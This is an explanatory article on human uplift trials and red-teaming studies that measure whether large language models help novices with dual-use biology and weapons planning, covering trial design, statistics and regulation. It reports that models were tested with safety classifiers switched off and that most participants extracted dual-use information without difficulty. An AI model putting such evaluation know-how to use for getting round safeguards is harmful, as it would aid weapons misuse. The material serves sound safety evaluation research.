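# Human uplift trials and red-teaming studies of AI: confidentiality, honest effort and the protection of participants

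## What a human uplift trial measures and how one is run

A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give one group of participants the system (the AI arm), give a comparison group only ordinary tools, usually just the internet (the control arm), and set both groups the same task. The uplift is how much better the AI arm does. The trials that matter most to policy test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They address the worry that a model might help a novice, someone with little or no training in the field, make a weapon. Other researchers have run the same kind of experiment on programming, legal work and customer service.

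*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents how leading organisations use the word "uplift" in conflicting ways. The research institute RAND uses it to mean any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it to mean help to bad actors in causing real-world harm. OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model, with no human participants involved. The word also presumes an improvement, but a trial may well find no change or a loss.

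### Why a model's own score is not enough

Developers mostly test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark score describes the model working alone, and a person working with the model can do much worse. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions from the non-profit SecureBio. Experts averaged 22% on portions of it, novices with LLMs scored 28%, and the latest models with no human involved scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices could in principle have matched the model by copying its answers, but they scored about half as high. Some of that gap may exist only because the models tested alone were newer than the ones the novices used.

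The 28% comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), in which 57 novices had up to 13 hours for in silico tasks, which are done on a computer or on paper. Here too, models alone often beat the novices using them across the eight task sets. The LLMs still helped the novices, who outscored experts with only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores.

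The gap between a model's benchmark results and its help to novices is wider for wet-lab tasks, which people do by hand in a biology laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, chose models for their strong benchmark results but found no significant effect on their main outcome. One explanation they offer is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Participants also left much of the tool unused (40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image), and both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

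Red-teaming, the other common way to look for danger, has testers probe a system for harmful behaviour or dangerous capability, usually without a comparison group. One alarming transcript can prove that a model is able to produce such output, but not whether the tester would have got as far with a search engine, or whether most people would get that far at all. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe this limit in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. In practice, the labels overlap. A 2024 RAND "red-team study" randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without an LLM, which makes it a small uplift trial, and Gupta and colleagues call the 527 participants in their own trial red teams.

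### One trial from start to finish

Hong and colleagues describe a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. It addressed the threat of a novice trying to build a virus from its known genetic sequence with nobody to ask for help. Having participants make a dangerous virus would be unethical, so the researchers chose five laboratory tasks that require similar skills. These included accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a modified virus of a kind that laboratories use to carry genes. Each task had a measurable pass mark. The primary outcome, the one result the researchers had committed to judging the trial by, was completion of the three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Participants received the goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included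 irrelevant ones.

The team then advertised around Boston, at universities, on social media and at community events for adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. It enrolled 153 people, four-fifths of them undergraduates. All gave written consent first, knowing they could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had spent. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing. An institutional review board, a committee that reviews research on people before it starts, had approved the protocol. Everyone then took safety training and a four-hour course in using LLMs. The course came before the team assigned participants to arms, so that both groups started with the same grounding.

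Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between the arms to the AI, because it leaves no systematic reason for one arm to be more able or motivated than the other. An independent statistician assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm, using a program that drew on a public source of random numbers. The team had registered in advance exactly when the program would read those numbers, so nobody could rerun the draw until it gave a convenient result.

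Participants then worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The two arms worked in separate rooms. Study laptops and the network blocked AI tools for the control arm, and neither arm was allowed to study the tasks at home. The AI arm used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests) switched off. Staff ran the sessions but gave no technical help.

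Each participant had a code name for scoring, and two couriers who took no part in the assessment collected the samples and shuffled the arms together. This kept the staff who measured cell counts or virus yield from knowing whose work they had. Trials of planning need another method, because instruments cannot score a written plan. Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, had facilitators remove phrases such as "the LLM told me" from the plans. Two technical and two operational experts then rated every plan without knowing which arm had produced it, and the researchers called in another expert when ratings were too far apart. Participants themselves cannot be blinded, because they always know whether they have an AI system.

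Hong and colleagues followed an analysis plan that they had registered after the work began but before anyone knew which results belonged to which arm. Four of 77 people in the AI arm completed the core tasks, against five of 76 in the control arm. The task most favourable to AI was cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, a difference that chance could still explain (P = 0.059). The AI arm also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19% on the core sequence. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that there was none.

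Last came the report. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weighed the risks of publication and authorised it.

### Three ways to state the result

Suppose 20 of 50 people succeed at a task with AI and 10 of 50 succeed without it. The success rates are 40% and 20%, and researchers can compare them in three ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
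| Risk difference | 40% − 20% | 20 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | 40% ÷ 20% | 2.0 |
| Odds ratio | (20 ÷ 30) ÷ (10 ÷ 40) | 2.67 |

"Risk" is a term from medicine that here means the chance of success. Odds are successes divided by failures, which is why the last figure is larger than the risk ratio even though the data are the same. The two ratios differ greatly when success is common but are nearly equal when it is rare. For the core tasks in the Active Site trial, for example, the risk ratio is 0.79 and the odds ratio works out to 0.78.

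Readers often mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio, and authors sometimes encourage the mistake. Zhang and colleagues write that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than controls, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% for controls and over 17% for novices with LLMs, a risk ratio of roughly 3.5, which is still a large effect. The risk difference, about 12 percentage points, is the number of additional correct answers per hundred. A ratio is close to useless for judging a threat without the underlying rates, because a risk ratio of 2 can describe a rise from 20% to 40% or from one in a thousand to two in a thousand.

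*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for wording findings that guards against much of this. The template covers the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the comparison and the period. Applied to the Active Site trial, it would produce something like this: among 153 mostly undergraduate novices, assignment to mid-2025 LLMs plus the internet changed completion of three core laboratory tasks by about −1.4 percentage points over eight weeks, compared with the internet alone (risk ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a large loss to a large gain.

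### Three kinds of validity

A correct calculation can still mislead if it is based on the wrong trial. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a RAND-led study, gives the fullest account of how this happens and sorts the problems by three kinds of validity.

Construct validity is how well a study's setup and measurements match what the researchers care about. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity trial worried that if the simulated networks were unrealistic, there would be no reason to care about uplift measured on them. Another pointed out that researchers must narrow a threat to one or two pathways to study it, so a null result on one pathway doesn't rule out uplift on the others. The plans in the trial by Gupta and colleagues have a related weakness that no study design can fix, because experts can only estimate whether a plan would work.

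Internal validity concerns whether AI access, and nothing else, produced the difference between the arms. Contamination, where control participants use AI against the rules, undermines it. A model that changes during the study can also undermine it if only some participants get the new version. The Active Site team gave its AI arm two newly released models partway through. The whole arm got them at the same time, so the comparison between arms is still valid, but the trial measured the effect of access to a changing set of models rather than to any single model.

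External validity is whether a result holds for other people, settings and times. Nobody can recruit real attackers, so trials use students, who have different motives and far less time. Results also become outdated as models change. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the Active Site transcripts and notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials for it, 31 had used the wrong DNA pieces or the wrong method in their last attempt, often after bad advice from a model. Of the 29 who had both right, 12 succeeded. Some of the other 31 might have failed at the bench anyway, but the low uplift now seems weaker evidence that chatbots can't help with laboratory skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could give a different result.

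These aims conflict. A locked-down laboratory keeps the control arm from using AI, but it is very different from the places where people would actually use AI.

Paskov and colleagues drew all this from interviews in July and August 2025 with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. RAND published the work in March 2026 as a working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*. The researchers started with people who had published studies, asked each interviewee for more names and approached 53 people in all. The interviews covered 16 studies with a median of 110 participants, and six of the studies were on biology. Nine of the 16 were already public, four were under review, and the teams behind the other three did not expect to publish them, for proprietary or security reasons.

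The sample is a good guide to what goes wrong in academic and non-profit trials, but a poor guide to what happens inside AI companies, which run many of the trials that bear on a model's release. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, despite repeated invitations, and 14 of the 16 worked at institutions in the United States. Sixteen interviews can establish that a problem exists, but not how common it is. Shen Zhou Hong and Xavier Roberts-Gaal, who co-wrote the interview study, also worked on the Active Site trial, so the two sources are not wholly independent.

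### Where the results go

Most large developers have published a safety framework, a policy that ties a model's release to thresholds of danger. Gupta and colleagues compared the frameworks of Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and found that they share this principle but differ considerably in how they would measure whether a model has crossed a threshold. In their own trial for Amazon, they decided before scoring began how much improvement would count. It had to be statistically significant, equal to at least a tenth of the scoring range, and present both when participants wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they revised an earlier one. Of the four weapon types tested (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), only radiological met these criteria. Amazon retrained the model, updated its content filters and retested it before wider release, and the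 result was then below the thresholds.

Legal requirements for evaluations are more general. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them for systemic risks, according to CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary, and the European Commission accepts adherence as a way to show compliance. Signatories commit to evaluations "such as benchmarking, red teaming, and human uplift studies", according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's power to enforce the rules began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations, Paskov and colleagues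 note.

Most of the dispute over how to run the trials is between four views. The first is that researchers should pay participants fairly and trust them to follow the rules and try hard. The second is that the trials should adopt the standards of clinical trials. The third is that researchers should restrict what they publish, in case it helps an attacker, and the fourth is that the welfare of red-teamers should come first. A single trial can combine these approaches. Active Site, for example, paid participants by the hour, registered its outcomes in advance, had outside experts vet publication, and let participants leave without losing their earnings.

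## The case for trusting paid participants

The simplest way to run a human uplift trial is to pay people by the hour, tell them clearly what they may use, log whatever is easy to log, and trust them on the rest. Zhang and colleagues largely did this in a trial published in February 2026, a joint project of SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that sells training data and model testing to AI developers. They write in an appendix on ethics that the study "relied on the honest effort of the participants". Honest effort here means really trying to do as well as one can within the rules of one's arm of the trial. The trial's headline figure of 4.16 is the largest in a list of eleven uplift studies that Gupta and colleagues compiled, so it matters whether trust was enough.

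### Who did what

The researchers recruited two groups of self-described biology novices. The first was ten people from mostly non-technical backgrounds, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating from task to task between having AI access and having only the internet. Each person therefore served as their own comparison, with traits such as slow reading present in both conditions.

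The second group was 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds who could program in Python. Each typically did one long task, and the researchers randomly assigned the task and the condition.

| Test set | Tasks | People per task | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
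| LAB-Bench | 28 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| World Class Biology | 20 | 2 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | 1 | 4 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 3 | 15 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | 1 | 15 | 13 hours |

The ten non-technical participants did the first six sets. Most of those questions are about laboratory practice, such as why a virology procedure failed, how to handle a pathogen, or what a DNA sequence or figure shows. The programmers did the last two sets, which included writing code for a laboratory robot and a virus design task that began with two hours of reading. According to this table, the ten non-technical participants made 394 attempts, about 39 each.

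Participants opened the question, a blank document for notes and a timer. Every half hour they submitted their best guess and a confidence rating. They stopped when time ran out or when they judged they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint. In the AI condition they had a tool with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models. Once an hour they could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. In the control condition they could use the ordinary web but no LLM, and they had to switch Google to its "Web" tab to avoid its AI summaries.

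### The argument from hourly pay

The study's tool logged every query except those to Deep Research, whose reports participants uploaded themselves. Researchers could use such a log to catch a control participant who opened the study's own tool, but not someone who asked ChatGPT on a phone, which Zhang and colleagues concede they cannot rule out. They argue that most people on the written tasks had "little to no incentive to cheat" because they were in-person staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for right answers. Participants earned $28 an hour for the written tasks and $50 for the coding tasks.

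This argument has some merit. A bonus for success gives a control participant a reason to break the rules, and the Active Site trial, which did pay a bonus for finishing, also blocked AI tools on its network. But participants can have other motives. Searching for 90 minutes through papers one cannot follow is tedious, and staff may want to look competent in front of their employer. One programmer in the control arm wrote that web searches and code documentation had felt "completely ineffective". The argument also applies only to most of the ten people on written tasks, and not to the 47 programmers.

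A better defence is that control participants who secretly use AI raise the control scores, so their cheating can only shrink the measured uplift. On the Virology Capabilities Test, participants averaged 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. If cheats scored as well as the AI condition and everyone else in the control condition got nothing right, cheating on about 18% of control attempts would account for the whole 5.1%. The true share was presumably lower, because honest participants must have got some questions right.

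Low effort is more worrying because it can push the result the other way. Participants paid by the hour earn the same however hard they search. If people gave up sooner without AI, perhaps because they knew how much easier the task would be with it, the trial would overstate the uplift, and researchers could not detect this from the query logs.

### Speed, cost and breadth

The practical case for this design is easier to make. Multiplying the tasks, people and time limits in the table gives at most 1,236 hours of work, or about $44,000 in wages at the stated rates, excluding staff time and model access. The Active Site trial offered its 153 participants up to 156 hours each, or nearly 24,000 hours in total. Because each of the ten written-task participants answered many questions, this design covered over 200 questions in six subject areas without recruiting hundreds of people. Some earlier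 uplift trials had only 8 to 10 participants.

Scale AI also kept the risk down by running the study on computers. It explains that it chose this format because anyone hoping to misuse the knowledge would still have to act on it in the real world.

Speed matters because models change quickly, but publication was slow even though the data were easy to collect. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, halfway through the trial, and the paper appeared nine months later. A developer using the same design in-house could act on the results much sooner.

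### Results

Novices with LLMs outscored novices without them on seven of the eight test sets. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without LLMs and over 17% with them. The largest gap was on one of the three coding tasks, where the average score was 77.8% with AI and 16.7% without. On another, nobody in either arm scored any points. The exception was Long-Form Virology, where the control arm averaged 58.2% and the AI arm 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suspect the task was too easy to do unaided because they gave every participant the key research paper.

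Novices with LLMs beat internet-only experts on three of the four test sets that both attempted, including the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (41.3% to 31.0%). The experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (32.5% to 25.3%). But novices had up to 90 minutes a question on these two sets, while experts had 15 to 30. The extra time probably mattered, because on most test sets scores in the AI condition rose as participants worked, while control scores hardly moved. Novices recorded a guess every half hour, so it would be fairer to compare their answers at 30 minutes with the experts' final ones.

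Models working alone often did even better than novices with AI help. The models scored 49.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, while the assisted novices scored 25.3% and 42.2%. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so some novices may have rejected correct answers. People with AI clearly beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, 27.8% to 21.1%, but some participants had found questions from that set online, so the result is poor evidence that the humans added anything.

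### What an odds ratio of 4.16 means

The trial's 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Converting it into accuracy takes three steps, starting from the control condition's 5%:

1. The odds of a right answer without AI are 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053.
2. Multiplying by 4.16 gives the odds with AI, 0.219.
3. Odds of 0.219 correspond to an accuracy of 0.219 ÷ 1.219, or 18%.

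That is 3.6 times the control accuracy. The paper's rounded figures, 17% and 5%, give 3.4. Converted the same way, the confidence interval runs from about 12% to 27% accuracy, or 2.4 to 5.3 times the control accuracy.

Other writers have treated the odds ratio as a ratio of accuracies. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, has "roughly 4x more accurate", and the list by Gupta and colleagues has "4.16× accuracy uplift". The error is modest for the overall result but larger on individual test sets where right answers were more common (the odds ratios in the last two rows are calculated from the percentages):

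| | Internet only | With LLMs | Ratio of accuracies | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, adjusted | about 5% | over 17% | about 3.4 | 4.16 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 6.1 |

The overall figure of 17% is far below the scores on these two sets, probably because it estimates how a typical person would do on a typical question. Such an estimate is lower than the plain average when most questions are hard and a few are much easier.

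### Testing the design

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which came out three months after the trial, recommends a strict P value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. The overall result easily meets that threshold, since a confidence interval that far above 1 implies a P value many times smaller. Individual results are less certain. The coding task averages of 77.8% and 16.7% match 7 successes out of 9 and 1 out of 6, which would fit the 15 people the table lists. If those are the actual counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time.

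The ten people on written tasks alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, which is weaker than random assignment because they could tell which condition came next and picked their own tasks from a shared spreadsheet. They had to work on whichever test set had the fewest completed tasks, which limited their choice but left more room for bias than a random draw. Whatever someone learned from a model in one task could also help them in the next task without it, which would shrink the measured uplift. If only one person attempted each question in Humanity's Last Exam, as the table indicates, the answers with and without AI were to different questions.

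The small number of people is a bigger limitation. There were 57 participants, about half the median of 110 in the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, and ten of the 57 made almost nine-tenths of all the attempts. With more questions, researchers can measure those ten more precisely, but they learn little about how another ten would do. Some participants also had experience in evaluating LLMs and writing prompts for them, so not all were ordinary chatbot users. The researchers also took novice status on trust, and one supposed novice in the LAB-Bench control group mentioned drawing on past wet-lab work.

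Participants' expectations of AI may also have affected how they worked. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but say that no placebo for an LLM exists. Paskov and colleagues also list expectancy effects among the problems that the usual remedies from other fields do not solve. Zhang's team did guard against its own bias. The researchers who collected the data saw no results until collection was over, and they had access to the answers only for the two test sets that were already public.

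The guidelines also advise researchers to use one version of a model throughout. Zhang and colleagues instead added Claude Opus 4 when it came out, to match what real users would have. They report that only 11% of participants used it and that it had no significant effect on the results. But 11% of 57 is about six people, which is too few to detect an effect unless it is very large.

In Long-Form Virology, the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for human participants. That section accounted for three of the ten criteria for the final part, so they scored people on the other seven but the models on all ten. Both arms had the same faulty instructions, so the comparison between them still holds. The comparison between people and models is much weaker, especially because two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts and scored zero for each refusal.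 With 15 participants, the trial was also too small to show that AI made no difference to this task.

### Criticism and replies

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with help from Claude, argues that the trial was overambitious because 17% accuracy is poor whatever the multiplier, the sample was small and uneven, and only Long-Form Virology was really dual-use (useful for both peaceful and harmful ends). The point about the sample is fair. The accuracy looks less poor when compared with the experts' score of only 22.2% on the Virology Capabilities Test, although they had less time. The claim about dual use goes too far. A question about growing a virus can be dual-use without triggering a safety filter, and Zhang and colleagues note that models refused prompts in other test sets too.

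The post's criticism is stronger on safeguards. According to the paper's abstract, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting dual-use information out of the models. In Scale AI's summary, this becomes nearly 90% "indicating no meaningful barriers". The researchers had an LLM read participants' written reflections and mark any that described a struggle with safety filters. It marked 10.4%, and the 89.6% is the rest. The suggested topics for these reflections included moments when a model was unhelpful or frustrating, but refusals were not among them, so many participants may not have thought to mention them. It is also unclear whether the figure counts people. Every percentage for the AI condition in that table is a multiple of 1/77, which is impossible with 57 participants. Perhaps the researchers counted a person's work on each test set separately. As the post points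 out, if most of the questions were unlikely to trigger a safeguard, the lack of complaints shows little about how well safeguards work.

The post's author also wonders whether the same person should have tried the same question first without AI and then with it. Gupta and colleagues did something similar in their trial for Amazon, where one group wrote an attack plan unaided and revised it with the model the next day. In at least one weapon domain, AI had significant effects in opposite directions on new plans and on revised ones, so testing people twice would have complemented the alternating design but could not have replaced it.

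*From Protocol to Pipette* is more favourable. It calls this trial and the Active Site trial the most rigorous attempts so far to measure the risk, and concludes from them that AI is removing the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the step from digital tasks to the laboratory an urgent open question. The conclusion is plausible, but the commentary describes both studies as randomised trials, which is only partly true of this one. The two studies also enforced the ban on AI and defined success differently, so laboratory work alone may not explain the contrast between their results.

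## The case for clinical-trial standards

Some researchers argue that a trial that may decide whether a company releases a model should not depend on anyone's good faith, including their own. Medicine has had decades to develop rules for trials in which a wrong result can lead to deaths and the sponsor hopes for a particular outcome. Uplift trials have both features, so these researchers say the same rules should apply.

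*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues at length for applying clinical-trial standards to the evaluation of advanced AI, which it calls "a domain with virtually no established standards of best practice". It cites the record of other sciences as a warning. In the social and behavioural sciences, only about half of published claims hold up when other researchers test them on new data, and the effects are typically less than half their original size. Even in fields that require authors to share data and code, about a quarter of articles contain non-trivial coding errors.

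Medicine's main tools are two checklists. CONSORT lists what a report of a randomised trial must contain, and SPIRIT does the same for the protocol, the plan written before the trial starts. Both have extensions for AI. CONSORT-AI, for example, adds 14 items, such as which version of the algorithm the trial used. But these extensions are written for medical settings and for treatments that stay the same throughout the trial.

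Hong and colleagues reported the Active Site trial to the CONSORT 2025 standard. The trial was the largest public one of AI help for novices in this kind of biology when their paper appeared in February 2026, so it is the best available test of whether clinical-trial standards suit uplift research.

### What each safeguard prevents

The Active Site trial ran five days a week from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Participants could use the study's laptops and phones only during sessions. They could not use email or messaging, and they could read online forums but not post on them, so nobody could ask an outsider for help.

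Pre-registration stops researchers from choosing their main result after they have seen the data. Active Site committed to the three core tasks before the first session. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions. Among the other 128, 79.7% of the AI arm succeeded at cell culture, against 62.5% of the control arm (P = 0.025). A team without that commitment could have announced that AI significantly improves novices' laboratory skills, or used the core tasks to announce that people with AI did slightly worse.

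Medical trials also analyse all participants in the arm they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they took the treatment. People who drop out differ from those who stay, so if AI access affects who drops out, a comparison of only those who stay is no longer randomised. Active Site's main analysis therefore covers all 153 participants, including two in the AI arm who withdrew within 48 hours without opening a model.

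Without independent randomisation, staff could steer promising people into one arm. Active Site's random numbers came from a beacon run by NIST, the US standards agency, and anyone can repeat the draw to check it. The independent statistician then loaded the assignments directly into a database that hid them from staff.

Randomisation still leaves chance differences between the arms. Twelve people in the AI arm had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, against three in the control arm. Any effect of this imbalance should have helped the AI arm, so it is unlikely to explain the lack of uplift. For trials with fewer than 500 people, the guidelines recommend randomising separately within levels of expertise and AI experience, which would reduce such imbalances. Active Site randomised separately only by preferred session, morning or afternoon, to ensure enough bench space.

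Blinded scoring keeps assessors from judging one arm's borderline results more leniently. At Active Site, participants used pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf" in the laboratory but labelled their samples with a separate secret ID. Couriers delivered the samples in batches so that arrival times would not identify participants either.

Instruments produced most of the scores, which left little room for favouritism in scoring. Blinding mattered more after the last session, when the researchers cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level. They explain that the original mark was unrealistic with the supplies they could give participants, and that they based the new one on what their own staff could achieve. If the researchers had known which samples came from which arm, readers would have to wonder whether they had picked the mark that gave the result they wanted. The guidelines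 also recommend reporting results under both the old and the new criteria.

The statistics need similar protection, because researchers can often find a test that makes a nonsignificant result significant. Active Site had registered a common test for comparing two proportions, but that test is unreliable when very few people succeed, so the team switched to an exact test in its full analysis plan, before it knew who was in which arm. Both tests were one-sided, so they could detect only a benefit from AI. Most medical trials use two-sided tests, which would roughly double the P value of 0.059 for cell culture.

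Full reporting is the safeguard that uplift research most often lacks. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained about model cards, the documents that companies publish with new models: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" Active Site's paper gives the result for every task, lists the changes to the pass marks and links to the analysis code. It also names its funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI companies. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers say that funders had no authority over the design. Drug trials have long had similar conflicts of interest with sponsors, and the guidelines ask researchers to flag any support from companies whose products they are testing.

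### What the trial found

| Task | Purpose | AI arm | Control arm | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | Warm-up: measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | Keeping human cells alive and growing | 69% | 55% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | Assembling pieces of DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | Making a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
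| RNA quantification | Measuring how much genetic material a sample holds | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | Main outcome | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |

The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences is statistically significant. In cell culture, it also succeeded about six days sooner.

When the researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI arm had a higher completion rate than the control arm on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a modest early lead shows up again at each later step.

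Because so few people finished the core tasks, the team later combined all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and personal skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true figure has a 95% probability of falling in that range if the model is right. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%.

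The observed ratio for the core tasks combined was 0.79, but the same model gives 1.32 because it also uses results from tasks on which the AI arm did better. This is a reasonable way to handle limited data. By clinical standards, however, an analysis that researchers add afterwards can suggest an effect but not confirm it.

Active Site blurs this distinction in its summary for general readers. It gives its best estimate of the uplift on the core tasks as between 0.69 and 2.4 times, a range that comes from the later statistical model. The planned analysis gives a wider range, 0.24 to 2.62.

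### Planning for too large an effect

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Active Site aimed for 90% power and used pilot simulations to estimate success rates. In the control arm, it expected 53% of participants to succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at molecular cloning and 42% at virus production. Multiplying these rates gives 13% for the whole sequence. Active Site also assumed that people who did well at cell culture would tend to do well at virus production, which raised the expected rate to 18.8%. For the AI arm, it expected 40.4%. A trial needs only about 75 people per arm to detect a gap that wide.

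The forecast for cell culture was close, but the control arm's actual success rates for cloning and virus production were 18% and 12%. As a result, only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks. If two more people in the AI arm had finished, that arm would have been ahead.

Doubling the odds of success from a starting rate of 6.6% would bring the AI arm to about 12.3%. The trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the standard formula, 90% power to detect a doubling would require about 440 people per arm, nearly six times as many as Active Site had.

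The trial's result is more informative in percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the arms runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points, far below the 21.6-point gain the researchers had planned for. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who feared that mid-2025 chatbots would let a large share of novices complete this work, but the result is still compatible with a rise from one success in fifteen to one in eight.

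Outside experts had also expected too much. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. The median forecast was a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, while the virologists' medians were 30% and 40%.

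Forecasts like these make it harder to dismiss a null result as obvious, and they let researchers see whether a trial changes anyone's mind. Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small shift seems right for a trial with so little statistical power. The forecasters also said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without.

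### The 33 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines* appeared in May 2026, too late for Active Site to use. It groups 33 guidelines under five principles: construct validity, internal validity, external validity, statistical conclusion validity (whether the numbers support the claimed effect) and transparency.

Many of the guidelines are standard medical practice, such as naming a single main outcome in advance. Others deal with problems particular to AI:

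- Researchers should log what participants actually do with the model.
- The control arm should have the same interface with the AI features switched off, so that a better-designed tool does not pass for a better model.
- Researchers should measure people's skill with AI before assigning them to arms.
- They should write down beforehand how they think AI will help, and how it might fail to. Otherwise a null result is hard to interpret.
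- They should track dropouts and data quality during the trial, and decide in advance what would make them pause or stop.

The guidelines also tie the strength of a claim to how far others can check it. At the lowest of four levels, researchers disclose what they did. At the second they share their data, code and materials, and at the third an independent party confirms that these are complete and that the code runs. At the fourth, outsiders must repeat the analysis, try other reasonable methods or rerun the study with new participants.

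The most debatable guideline is the P value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. Its stated purpose is to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5%. That makes sense when a company claims that its product makes workers faster. In a safety trial, missing a real danger may be the worse mistake, and a stricter threshold makes it more likely unless the trial enrolls more people. For the doubling of odds discussed above, a two-sided test at 0.005 would need about 850 people per arm.

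Equivalence testing, which the guidelines mention only briefly, suits safety trials better. Researchers decide in advance the largest uplift they would tolerate, and they call the model safe on that measure only if the data rule out anything larger. They then have to show that the model is safe, and a small or careless trial can no longer be mistaken for evidence that it is.

*Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that smaller teams may lack the resources to do everything it recommends, and that nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research.

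### Time and money

One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says the trial needed four people's dedicated attention for over a year and cost $1.9 million. Four frontier models came out while it was running. The AI arm received two new models, one with about two weeks to go and the other with four days. But companies typically have only a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a model's planned release.

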